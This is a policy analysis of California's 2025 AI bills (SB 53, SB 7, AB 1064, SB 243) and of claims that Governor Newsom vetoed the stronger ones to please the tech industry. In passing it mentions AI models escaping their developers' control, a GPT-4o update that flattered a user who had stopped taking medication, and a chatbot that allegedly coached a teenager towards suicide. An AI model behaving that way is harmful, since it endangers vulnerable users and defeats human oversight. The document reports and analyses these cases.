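# The criticism that Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed stronger AI bills in 2025 to appease industry

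## What did Newsom sign and veto in 2025?

In the autumn of 2025, Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, signed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He then vetoed two other AI bills, which dealt with employers' use of software to fire or discipline workers and children's use of companion chatbots. Labour unions, child-safety groups and some legislators accused him of signing the mild bill and vetoing the stronger ones to please the technology industry. Newsom said the two vetoed bills were too broad.

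Newsom signed Senate Bill (SB) 53, Senator Scott Wiener's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September. On 13 October he vetoed SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act", and Assembly Bill (AB) 1064, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25* (2025) lists both among 49 vetoes, alongside bills on menopause care, metal shredding and children's restaurant meals. The same day, he signed SB 243, a narrower law by Senator Steve Padilla on companion chatbots, which simulate a sustained humanlike relationship with the user.

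Under the state constitution, as reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, a bill becomes law if the governor signs it or lets the deadline pass without acting. The deadline is normally 12 days, but for bills still on his desk when the Legislature breaks at the end of an odd-numbered year's session, it is 30 days after the break, which in 2025 meant 13 October. To stop a bill, he must return it with his objections, in a letter known as the veto message. He can strike out individual items of spending but cannot edit anything else, so Newsom had to accept SB 7 and AB 1064 as written or veto them.

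The Legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, according to NBC Bay Area. AB 1064 had passed the Assembly 60-8 and the Senate 31-6, so its original supporters could have overridden Newsom. SB 7 had passed the Senate 28-9, also enough for an override, but its 45-17 vote in the Assembly was nine short. Neither veto was overridden. The Assembly struck the AB 1064 veto from its file on 22 January 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1064*, a page on a bill-tracking site, and the Senate did the same with SB 7 on 2 March. Overrides are rare even for bills with enough votes, so little can be inferred from this outcome. CalMatters (2024), a news outlet that covers state government, found that about 90% of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds support, and that the Legislature had not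 attempted an override since 1979.

### SB 53 and the bill it replaced

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, contains both thresholds. When Newsom signed the law, San Francisco Public Press counted five companies covered by it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

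SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

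The developer publishes a transparency report with each new model, and a large developer adds a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months by default.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose best model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service would not have to report the theft under that clause until someone was hurt.

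The whistleblower rules bar developers from retaliating against employees who warn the state Attorney General, federal authorities or their own superiors about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They protect only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, which leaves out most engineers. SB 53 also sets up a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research. That part takes effect only if the Legislature funds it.

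Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, by suing a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. A developer can be fined for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making false statements, or breaking its own framework. San Francisco Public Press divided $1 million by 50 victims and got $20,000 per life, but that calculation treats the fine as a penalty for causing a disaster. A company that published and reported everything honestly, followed its framework and still released a model that helped kill 50 people would owe nothing under this clause, though other laws might well apply.

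SB 53 differs greatly from Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have regulated how companies build and release frontier models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), he then convened a group of experts on frontier AI policy, who reported in June 2025, and SB 53 adopted some of their recommendations with "a narrower, transparency-focused approach". The two bills are easy to confuse because they share some figures that have different meanings, such as $500 million, which is a measure of damage in SB 1047 and of company revenue in SB 53. The left-hand column below follows the bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

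| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity, ability to shut the model down | No duty tied to the start of training |
| Release | Illegal if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Legal once the developer publishes its report |
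| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

The biggest loss from SB 1047 to SB 53 is the release rule. SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. SB 53 lets the company decide whether to release a model but requires it to explain its decision. The fines are also much smaller under SB 53. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public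 safety.

San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments in the last weeks of the session removed three provisions from SB 53: third-party audits, a $10 million maximum fine, and a duty to report stolen weights even if no one had been injured. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. The Assembly passed the final text 59-7 and the Senate 29-8, according to the official history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

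### SB 7: software that manages workers

SB 7 covered "automated decision systems", which it defined as software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that assists or replaces human judgment in decisions that materially affect people. It exempted spam filters, calculators and databases. The bill would have applied to nearly every California employer that used such software, including public agencies, and would have protected independent contractors as well as employees. GovBuddy's *SB 7* has the final text.

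SB 7's central rule would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline, fire or "deactivate" a worker, which means cutting a gig worker off from an app. An employer that relied primarily on software would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and to gather and consider other relevant information, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. A delivery company could still have fired a driver whom its software flagged for dismissal after repeated late deliveries, but only after this review and with a written notice that named a human contact and disclosed the use of the software.

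The bill also required employers to tell affected workers at least 30 days before introducing a system, tell job applicants if software would help with hiring, and keep a list of the systems in use. Once a year, workers could request the last 12 months of their own data that a system had primarily used in a disciplinary or dismissal decision. The bill banned some uses, including inferring a worker's race, religion or other protected status, and making customer ratings the only or primary input to employment decisions.

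The penalty was $500. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor could enforce the law and seek court orders and punitive damages, but workers could not sue on their own. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the Assembly's amendments to SB 7 removed the right to appeal a decision, the right to correct wrong data, the private right to sue, and the wording that applied the penalty to each violation. The final text still required employers to tell workers they had a right to correct their data, even though the amendments had removed that right.

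The bill's supporters described it as slightly tougher than its final text. In a letter of 3 October urging Newsom to sign, the state labour federation and allies including the digital-rights group EFF (2025), which hosts the letter, wrote that the reviewer "must also provide corroborating evidence". The bill required the reviewer to compile other relevant information "if any", so a reviewer who had none could still comply.

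### AB 1064 and SB 243: chatbots and children

AB 1064 rested on one prohibition. A company could not make a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six things, which the bill text in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) lists:

- encouraging the child to engage in self-harm, suicidal thinking, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
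- offering mental health therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity;
- erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- optimising for engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards above.

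The test is what a product could foreseeably do, so a company could break the law before any child was harmed. The fifth item is much vaguer than the rest. The official bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) describes it as "excessive sycophancy", but the prohibition covers any case of putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety, excessive or not.

A product counted as a companion chatbot only if it remembered earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and kept up a dialogue on personal matters. According to the Legislature's analysis, this covered general-purpose chatbots that behaved that way, such as the version of ChatGPT that allegedly coached a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, towards suicide. The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 per violation, and a child who suffered actual harm, or the child's parents, could have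 sued for actual and punitive damages.

Newsom did sign SB 243, which sets rules for operators of companion chatbots (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. They may not run a chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report the number of these referrals to the state each year.

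When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 243 passed the Senate 33-3 and the Assembly 59-1, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

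### What "stronger" can mean here

SB 53 and the two vetoed bills cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength. SB 53's maximum fine is 2,000 times SB 7's, but SB 53 covers a handful of companies and deals with rare catastrophes, while SB 7 would have covered ordinary firings by a large share of the state's employers. When AB 1064's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called it "the nation's strongest legislation" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the group was comparing it with other protections for children from companion chatbots, a comparison that can be checked.

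SB 1047 was clearly stronger than SB 53, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so it isn't one of the stronger bills he vetoed in 2025. It is relevant to the criticism only as background, because SB 53, the frontier AI bill he did sign, left out SB 1047's bans and audits.

In 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, both of which dealt with companion chatbots. If a 15-year-old talks every evening to a chatbot that has all three companion traits, and the company knows the user's age, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, send the break reminders and take the measures against sexual content. If the user gave a false birth year and the company doesn't know the real age, those duties don't apply, though the suicide protocol still does because it covers users of every age. SB 243 has no rule about eating disorders, so if the teenager describes a starvation diet and the chatbot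 encourages it, the company has not violated SB 243 as long as the required notices and protocols were in place.

AB 1064 would have required the company to address the risk of that diet conversation before offering the product. If the chatbot was foreseeably capable of encouraging disordered eating, the company could not have let the 15-year-old use it. The company could have blocked minors, fixed the behaviour, or removed one of the three companion features, such as memory of past sessions, so that the product no longer met the bill's definition. Until the end of 2026, the false birth year would have protected the company here too, because the ban would have applied only if the company actually knew the user was a child. From 1 January 2027, the company would have had to reasonably determine that the user was not a child, and an unverified birth year might not have been enough.

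AB 1064 was by far the stronger bill for this teenager, whether or not its test was workable. But unlike SB 243, it had no suicide protocol for adults, no break reminders and no reporting to the state. CalMatters (2025) reported that a ban on harmful chats failed while a bill "just requiring protocols for suicidal users became law", which somewhat understates SB 243 but is right about which bill was stronger. Newsom could have signed both bills, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) later described AB 1064 as "complementary" to SB 243.

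Newsom signed no milder bill on automated firing in 2025, so SB 7 can only be measured against the law at the time and some forthcoming privacy regulations. It was stronger than both, mainly because of its human reviewer and notice requirements, but much weaker than McNerney's original bill.

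## Were Newsom's stated reasons sound?

Newsom's stated reasons were only partly sound. He was right that SB 7's notice rules covered fairly minor software, and that AB 1064 set a standard that a general-purpose chatbot might never meet. But he barely addressed SB 7's central rule, on firing by software, when explaining his veto, and AB 1064 would not have kept minors off chatbots altogether.

### SB 7: notices and customer ratings

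In his veto message on SB 7, reprinted in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), Newsom first objected to the notices that employers would have had to give workers. He called them "unfocused" and complained that they applied to "any business using even the most innocuous tools".

Newsom was mostly right about the notice requirement. The bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Employment* (2025), defined an "employment-related decision" to include anything that materially affected a worker's schedule, tasks or training, as well as pay and dismissal, and it didn't exempt small firms. A café that used an app to suggest the weekly rota would have had to send its staff a stand-alone notice explaining what the app affected, what data it used, which parameters were known to skew its output and who made it. The bill required the same advance notice, and no more, from a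 warehouse whose software picked people to fire.

"Innocuous" is still a little strong, because a work schedule can determine how much an hourly worker earns. Once written, the notice would also have taken little work to send, since an employer could email it as a link. The state chamber of commerce's veto request, *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (CalChamber, 2025), proposed requiring notices only for high-stakes decisions, such as dismissal, in which humans play little or no part. That change would have answered Newsom's objection, but he could not amend the bill.

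Newsom added that the approach "fails to directly address incidents of misuse". That is true of the notices, but the bill would also have banned several specific misuses. For example, employers could not have used software to punish workers for exercising their legal rights or to collect data for a purpose they had not disclosed.

Newsom's one example of an overly broad restriction was the rule against making customer ratings the main input to employment decisions, which he said would take away a useful way to reward good workers. The example is accurate, because the rule covered pay and promotion as well as dismissal. A hotel chain could not have used software to award bonuses mainly on guests' ratings, but it could have given the ratings less weight, or had a manager read them and decide who got bonuses without software. A defender of the bill could also reply that customers' prejudices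 distort bonuses as much as firings. If the clause had covered only discipline and dismissal, Newsom's example would not have applied.

SB 7's supporters replied that it did not ban automated systems. McNerney said in the California Senate Rules Committee's *Employment* (2025), an analysis of the vetoed bill, that it "allows for the use of technology and tools" while ensuring human oversight. He was right, and this refutes the claim in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025), a letter from the tech trade group NetChoice, that SB 7 and AB 1064 were "essentially barring the adoption of AI". It is a weaker reply to Newsom's argument, which was about the breadth of the notices and restrictions.

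Newsom did not mention cost, but Lilly also cited a CalChamber estimate that SB 7 would cost businesses $524 million to $1 billion a year. The state has nearly 17 million wage and salary earners, so that is about $31 to $59 per worker. The estimate dates from June 2025, before the Assembly dropped the rights to appeal decisions and correct data, so the final bill would presumably have cost less.

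### Did other rules already cover automated firing?

Newsom's last reason was that new privacy regulations "partially covered" automated discipline and dismissal, and that the state should see how well they worked before passing another law. He cited only one of the two sets of rules on workplace software that California had just finished.

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its rules in July 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* (2025). Businesses had until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions*. That part applies when a business uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in a significant decision about someone.

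An employer that does this must first assess the risks. If the privacy risks outweigh the benefits, it cannot go ahead unless it reduces them enough, as the employment law firm Littler explains. It must also notify workers in advance, give them access to information about how the software was used, and let them opt out. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for employers that offer an appeal to a human, according to Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*.

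None of this applies if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision, as the National Law Review points out. In June, a coalition warned in a comment hosted by the privacy group EPIC (2025) that "even a modicum of human involvement" would take software outside the draft rules, letting an employer "self-certify itself out of coverage". That probably overstates the loophole in the final version, since Littler advises employers that the involvement must be "meaningful". Still, a company whose managers properly review the software's recommendations owes workers nothing under these rules.

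The other set came from the state's Civil Rights Council and took effect on 1 October 2025, twelve days before the veto. Using an automated system can break the law if it harms workers or applicants because of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic, according to the council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Employers must keep the system's data for at least four years, and a test or puzzle game that reveals a disability may count as an unlawful medical inquiry. The rules also cover disparate impact, where software treats everyone alike but disadvantages a protected group, according to Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025).

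| | Civil-rights rules | Privacy rules | SB 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software covered | Automated decision systems generally | Only software that replaces human judgment | Software that assists or replaces human judgment |
| Firing by software alone | Legal unless discriminatory | Legal, with a risk assessment, notice, access and some opt-outs | Illegal |
| Firing after a human reviews the software's advice | Legal unless discriminatory | Outside the rules if the review is meaningful | Legal; if the software was the main basis, the reviewer must consider other relevant information and the worker gets a notice |

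Suppose a delivery app cuts off a driver because a GPS fault made her deliveries look late. The civil-rights rules help her only if the fault is connected to a protected characteristic. If no human took part in the decision, the privacy rules let her find out how the software used her data, and perhaps let her appeal. SB 7 would have required someone to check the software's output against any other relevant evidence before the company cut her off. The privacy rules mostly give workers information about automated decisions, whereas SB 7 would also have stopped employers from leaving those decisions to software. Newsom's phrase "partially covered" was therefore accurate, but partial coverage was not a reason to reject the human-review rule, and he gave no other reason for rejecting it.

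Newsom had a better case on duplicate notices. Under SB 7, employers that gave the bill's notices did not have to give "substantially similar" ones required by other state laws, but the bill's next section kept businesses subject to the privacy agency's rules. A large company that used software to fire people could have had to follow both sets of rules. The Legislature could have fixed that by letting one notice satisfy both.

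Overlap with the privacy rules was the weakest of Newsom's three reasons, partly because waiting to see how those rules performed would have taken a long time. Employers did not have to comply until 2027 or submit information about their risk assessments to the agency until April 2028, according to Inside Privacy. SB 7 would have required notices about existing systems by April 2026.

### AB 1064: would it have banned chatbots for minors?

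Newsom's case against AB 1064 rested on his prediction that its broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using conversational AI. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he argued that teenagers must learn to use AI safely and to check its output for bias and misinformation, which they cannot do if the law keeps them away from it.

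The difficulty is the bill's standard that a chatbot be "not foreseeably capable" of any of the six listed harms. A language model usually picks its words partly at random and responds to whatever the user types. Its developer can test it on huge numbers of conversations and make failures rarer, but cannot show that they will never happen.

Suppose a chatbot puts a child's beliefs above accuracy in one conversation in a million. The chance of at least one failure in N conversations is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N, which is about 63% for a million conversations and over 99.99% for ten million. The failure rate is invented, but a company that had measured any rate above zero would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a failure. AB 1064 had no defence for companies that had taken reasonable precautions.

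The bill's own findings would have made that argument even harder to make. In the text archived by AGORA, the Legislature declared that safety measures work less well in long conversations, and a plaintiff could have quoted this against any company whose chatbot allowed such conversations.

The fifth item on the list, putting validation of a user's beliefs or desires above accuracy or safety, was the hardest to satisfy. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), quoted in the California Legislature's analysis, asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. A chatbot that answers "yes" puts validating the child's belief above accuracy, and most parents would want it to.

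The coalition's other examples are weaker. A chatbot can be both gentle and truthful with a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. Ordinary advice on healthy eating does not encourage disordered eating, although a company might reasonably worry about a child who has hidden an eating disorder. Lilly claimed that the bill required chatbots to "prioritize factual accuracy", which would have been a problem for religious conversations, but that phrase is not in the bill. The bill had a narrower rule that prohibited putting validation first.

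Chatbots were also already known to flatter users excessively. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model after four days because the chatbot had become too flattering. When one user said they had stopped taking their medication, it replied, "I am so proud of you". The episode shows why legislators wanted the rule and why a company could hardly claim that such failures were unforeseeable.

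A court might have read "foreseeably capable" more leniently, to mean likely in normal use despite sensible safeguards. But companies would have had to decide whether to serve California's teenagers before any court ruled, at the risk of state penalties and lawsuits from families. Some would probably have barred minors from companion chatbots, as Newsom feared.

But he went too far in extending this to conversational AI in general. AB 1064 covered only chatbots with all three companion features. The coalition argued in CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) that this might include "effectively all chatbots", because even asking whether a user needs anything could count as an unprompted emotional question. That reading is strained. A company could have switched off one of the three features on minors' accounts and kept the homework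 help and translation, and teenagers could have used that version to learn about AI, bias and misinformation.

Some of CCIA's objections did not fit the final bill. In its letter, CCIA objected to a rule on "developers" and products "intended to be used" by children, wording that is absent from the enrolled text. CCIA also warned that companies would be liable because some children would foreseeably lie about their age. But the bill's age rule already protected a company deceived by such a child, provided that, from 2027, the company had made a reasonable check of the child's age.

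The bill's defenders could point out that the Senate had already narrowed it. Amendments on 5 September removed whistleblower protections and limits on training AI with children's data, and confined the ban to companion chatbots, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). An earlier version described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee covered chatbots that could foreseeably cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment", which would have been even harder to rule out. Neither the Attorney General nor a court could add to the final list of harms. The sponsors' fact sheet, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, presented the bill as restricting chatbots that lacked safeguards.

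These changes address the complaint that AB 1064 covered too many products, but not the complaint about its test. The Senate kept the phrase "not foreseeably capable", and a closed list helps little when one item on it is so vague. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, backed the bill, which suggests he thought his office could enforce it, but doesn't show that companies could comply. Requiring companies to take reasonable measures, as SB 243 did for sexual content, would have met much of Newsom's objection.

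Newsom presented SB 243 as the foundation for further rules, but he overstated what it did. He wrote that it made operators "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material". The law requires only that they take reasonable measures to do so, and it excludes most erotic text, which AB 1064 would have covered.

He also promised to work with legislators on "a bill next year" that would let young people use AI safely. He agreed that more regulation was needed but rejected this bill's approach.

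### How closely did he follow the business groups?

Business groups made several of these arguments to Newsom more than three weeks before the vetoes. CalChamber sent a letter on SB 7 on 18 September with more than 50 co-signers, including the tech lobby group TechNet, winegrape growers and car washes. CCIA sent one on AB 1064 the next day, also on behalf of CalChamber, TechNet and two other groups.

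| Argument | Business letter | Newsom's message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 7: notices cover low-risk tools | Yes | Yes |
| SB 7: limits on customer ratings are harmful | Yes, they delay removal of unsafe contractors | Yes, they prevent rewards for good workers |
| SB 7: contractors should not be treated like employees | Yes | No |
| SB 7: giving workers their data is a burden | Yes | No |
| SB 7: wait for the privacy rules | No | Yes |
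| AB 1064: minors could lose access to chatbots generally | Yes | Yes |
| AB 1064: students would learn less about AI | Yes | Yes |
| AB 1064: free-speech, lawsuit and tax-revenue problems | Yes | No |
| AB 1064: try again next year | Yes | Yes |

The match is much closer on AB 1064. Newsom used CCIA's central argument, and his promise of a new bill resembles the group's request for a chance to "refine it in the next session". He left out CCIA's claim that the bill could cost the state up to $40 billion a year in tax revenue. That figure rests on the absurd assumption that a law on children's companion chatbots would make California miss out on most of AI's economic benefits.

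Newsom's reasoning on SB 7 differed from CalChamber's on independent contractors. CalChamber complained that the bill protected them, while Newsom praised the privacy rules for helping them understand how companies used their data. CalChamber's letter did not mention those rules. In February, CalChamber (2025) had objected to a draft of them, partly because it saw conflicts with existing statutory rights and exemptions.

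Even if Newsom's veto message matched the industry's letters perfectly, that would not settle whether he was persuaded or pressured. The message would resemble the letters if his staff had read them and found the arguments convincing, but also if he had decided to please the industry and needed respectable reasons. His lawyers could also have noticed the problem with "not foreseeably capable" without CCIA's help. Differences between the message and the letters would not clear him either, since a governor doing lobbyists a favour has good reason not to copy their letters.

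Newsom also gave similar reasons for vetoing bills in which technology companies had no obvious stake. In the same set of 2025 vetoes, he called a study of tariffs duplicative, a disaster-relief bill "overly broad" and new film-tax-credit reporting premature. His reasons were therefore likely to resemble the letters somewhat, whatever his motive. He did not follow every industry request either. NetChoice asked him to veto five bills, and he vetoed three but signed AB 56, which requires warnings for minors on social media.

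## What evidence is there that industry pressure decided the outcome?

The evidence that industry pressure decided the vetoes is circumstantial. Tech companies and trade groups lobbied hard against AB 1064, Newsom's office helped shape the milder chatbot law some of them preferred, and he vetoed most of the bills the industry clearly opposed. None of this shows that he would have signed AB 1064 or SB 7 without the lobbying. He also signed some tech laws over the industry's objections.

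### What the critics alleged

The accusations varied in strength. On the day of the veto, Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" over more than 150 bereaved families, according to her office's *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025). In that statement, she accused him of taking the industry's side but did not say why he had done so.

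James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on the tech lobby. In the organization's statement, he said Newsom was clearly "under tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby to veto" the bill. In Bauer-Kahan's press release, he went further and said the tech lobby "has killed" it. Neither statement described a specific contact between a company and the governor.

Steyer's colleague Danny Weiss sounded less certain about Newsom's thinking. He said in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that Common Sense needed "a better understanding of what the governor's concerns are", although the group also blamed lobbying in that article.

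Other critics objected to the vetoes without alleging industry pressure. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), an article for the privacy group EPIC, says the six tech bills Newsom vetoed would have given Californians more protection. It sets out his reasons without questioning his motives.

Newsom had faced a similar charge in 2024. After he vetoed SB 1047, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wrote that he had "listened to the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world".

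### Lobbying and advertising

The trade groups that opposed AB 1064 outspent two of its leading supporters by about five to one in the first half of 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, took these figures from state disclosure filings:

| Organisation | Position on AB 1064 | Lobbying, January to June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chamber of Progress, funded by Google, Apple, Amazon and others | Against | Nearly $200,000 |
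| TechNet | Against | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | Against | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and investors | Against | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | For | Over $94,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | For | $1,500 |

These totals cover all of an organisation's lobbying, and each trade group was active on many other bills, so the figures don't show how much anyone spent on AB 1064. They also stop in June, more than two months before the bill reached Newsom.

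Advertising is easier to trace. By late September, TechNet had spent roughly $10,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads against AB 1064. The American Innovators Network had spent over $50,000 on more than 90 ads about California politics, and over two dozen of them attacked the bill. If its ads all cost about the same, the ones attacking the bill cost around $14,000. That would bring the traceable advertising against AB 1064 on those two platforms to only about $24,000.

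Common Sense Media blamed the veto of AB 1064 on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". A campaign of that size would have to include the big companies' own lobbying. Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, its highest total since it began lobbying there in 2010, and Google more than $3.5 million, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Both companies listed AB 1064 among the bills they worked on, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026).

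If the campaign cost $2 million and Meta and Google paid for all of it, AB 1064 would have accounted for about a quarter of their lobbying spending for the year, in a session with more than 50 AI bills. That is possible, but it can't be confirmed from the published totals. Tech Oversight California, which was campaigning for AB 1064, said the industry spent at least $2.5 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). That figure seems to cover AI bills more generally.

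In February 2026, Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies had spent over $1 million hiring new lobbyists to fight her in the last week of the session. The Daily Journal said she had a point, because Meta's and Google's spending jumped in the second half of 2025. But a half-year total can't show what happened in one week, or how much of the money went to new lobbyists. Her account of the late hiring is at least consistent, since she had already complained in September about opponents hiring lobbyists "at the last minute", but the sum is unconfirmed.

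She added that, as a result, the bill "didn't make it to the governor's desk". That is wrong about AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, but it fits AB 1018, her bill on discrimination by automated tools, which she held back just before the Legislature adjourned. Tech industry concerns helped stop that bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). The delay allowed more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, according to Johnson's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. If Bauer-Kahan confused the two bills, some of the $1 million may have been unrelated to AB 1064.

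AB 1018 also shows why vetoes are an incomplete measure of the industry's influence. A company that gets a bill shelved or weakened in the Legislature doesn't need the governor to veto it. Late lobbying failed to stop AB 1064 in either house, so its opponents had to win over Newsom.

### Political money and donations to charity

In 2025 Meta put $20 million into a new committee to support state candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. This was its largest political payment in California and much more than it spent on lobbying. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a group that supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that such a "war chest" frightens even legislators it has not yet been used against.

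Meta's political spending explains little about Newsom's vetoes, though it is a reasonable worry about the Legislature. Term limits barred Newsom from running for governor again in 2026. The legislators Meta could spend against had passed AB 1064 by large majorities.

Meta also made 34 donations to charities and other nonprofits, worth $1,245,000 in total, at the request of California officials. These officials included Newsom and legislators of both parties, and Newsom's share of the total may have been small. His spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, said that these donations "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making". Wiener, the author of SB 53, had requested a $10,000 donation from Google, so politicians who opposed strict AI bills were not the only ones to make such requests.

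### Threats to leave California

Tech companies also told politicians to back down from restrictive AI rules "or they'll leave", according to *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025), a Los Angeles Times story in which activists said the tactic seemed to have worked. The story's continuation, *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025), describes a milder message, that other states also wanted the industry's investment and jobs.

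PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025) quotes Steyer as telling a newspaper that the companies "threaten to hurt the economy of California". PYMNTS also reported that Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared companies would leave, but his veto message does not mention that concern.

Moving to Texas would not have exempted a company from AB 1064 if it still offered companion chatbots to children in California. But a threat to leave could still have influenced Newsom by making him worry about jobs and tax revenue. He had good reason to worry, because CalMatters reported that he relied on the tech industry's large gains to balance the state budget. It also reported that he had vetoed several tech bills out of concern that overregulation would drive a young industry out of the state.

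Newsom was open about wanting the industry to prosper. When he signed SB 53, he said it protected communities while ensuring that the AI industry "continues to thrive" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). He was blunter when he vetoed AB 93, which would have made data centres disclose their water use. He wrote that California was well placed to support data centres and that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" on them before he understood the effect on businesses and consumers.

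These statements make it harder to show that pressure was decisive. A governor who already believes that strict rules could damage California's most valuable industry may veto them without any threat from industry. Lobbyists might still have influenced which bills he thought were harmful to the industry.

### Newsom's ties to the industry and the 2028 election

Newsom has been close to tech leaders since he was mayor of San Francisco in the 2000s, and wealthy Silicon Valley donors could help him if he runs for president in 2028. CalMatters called him a "reliable politician in the industry's corner" while other Democrats pushed for more regulation. He also opposed a proposed wealth tax that would have affected tech executives.

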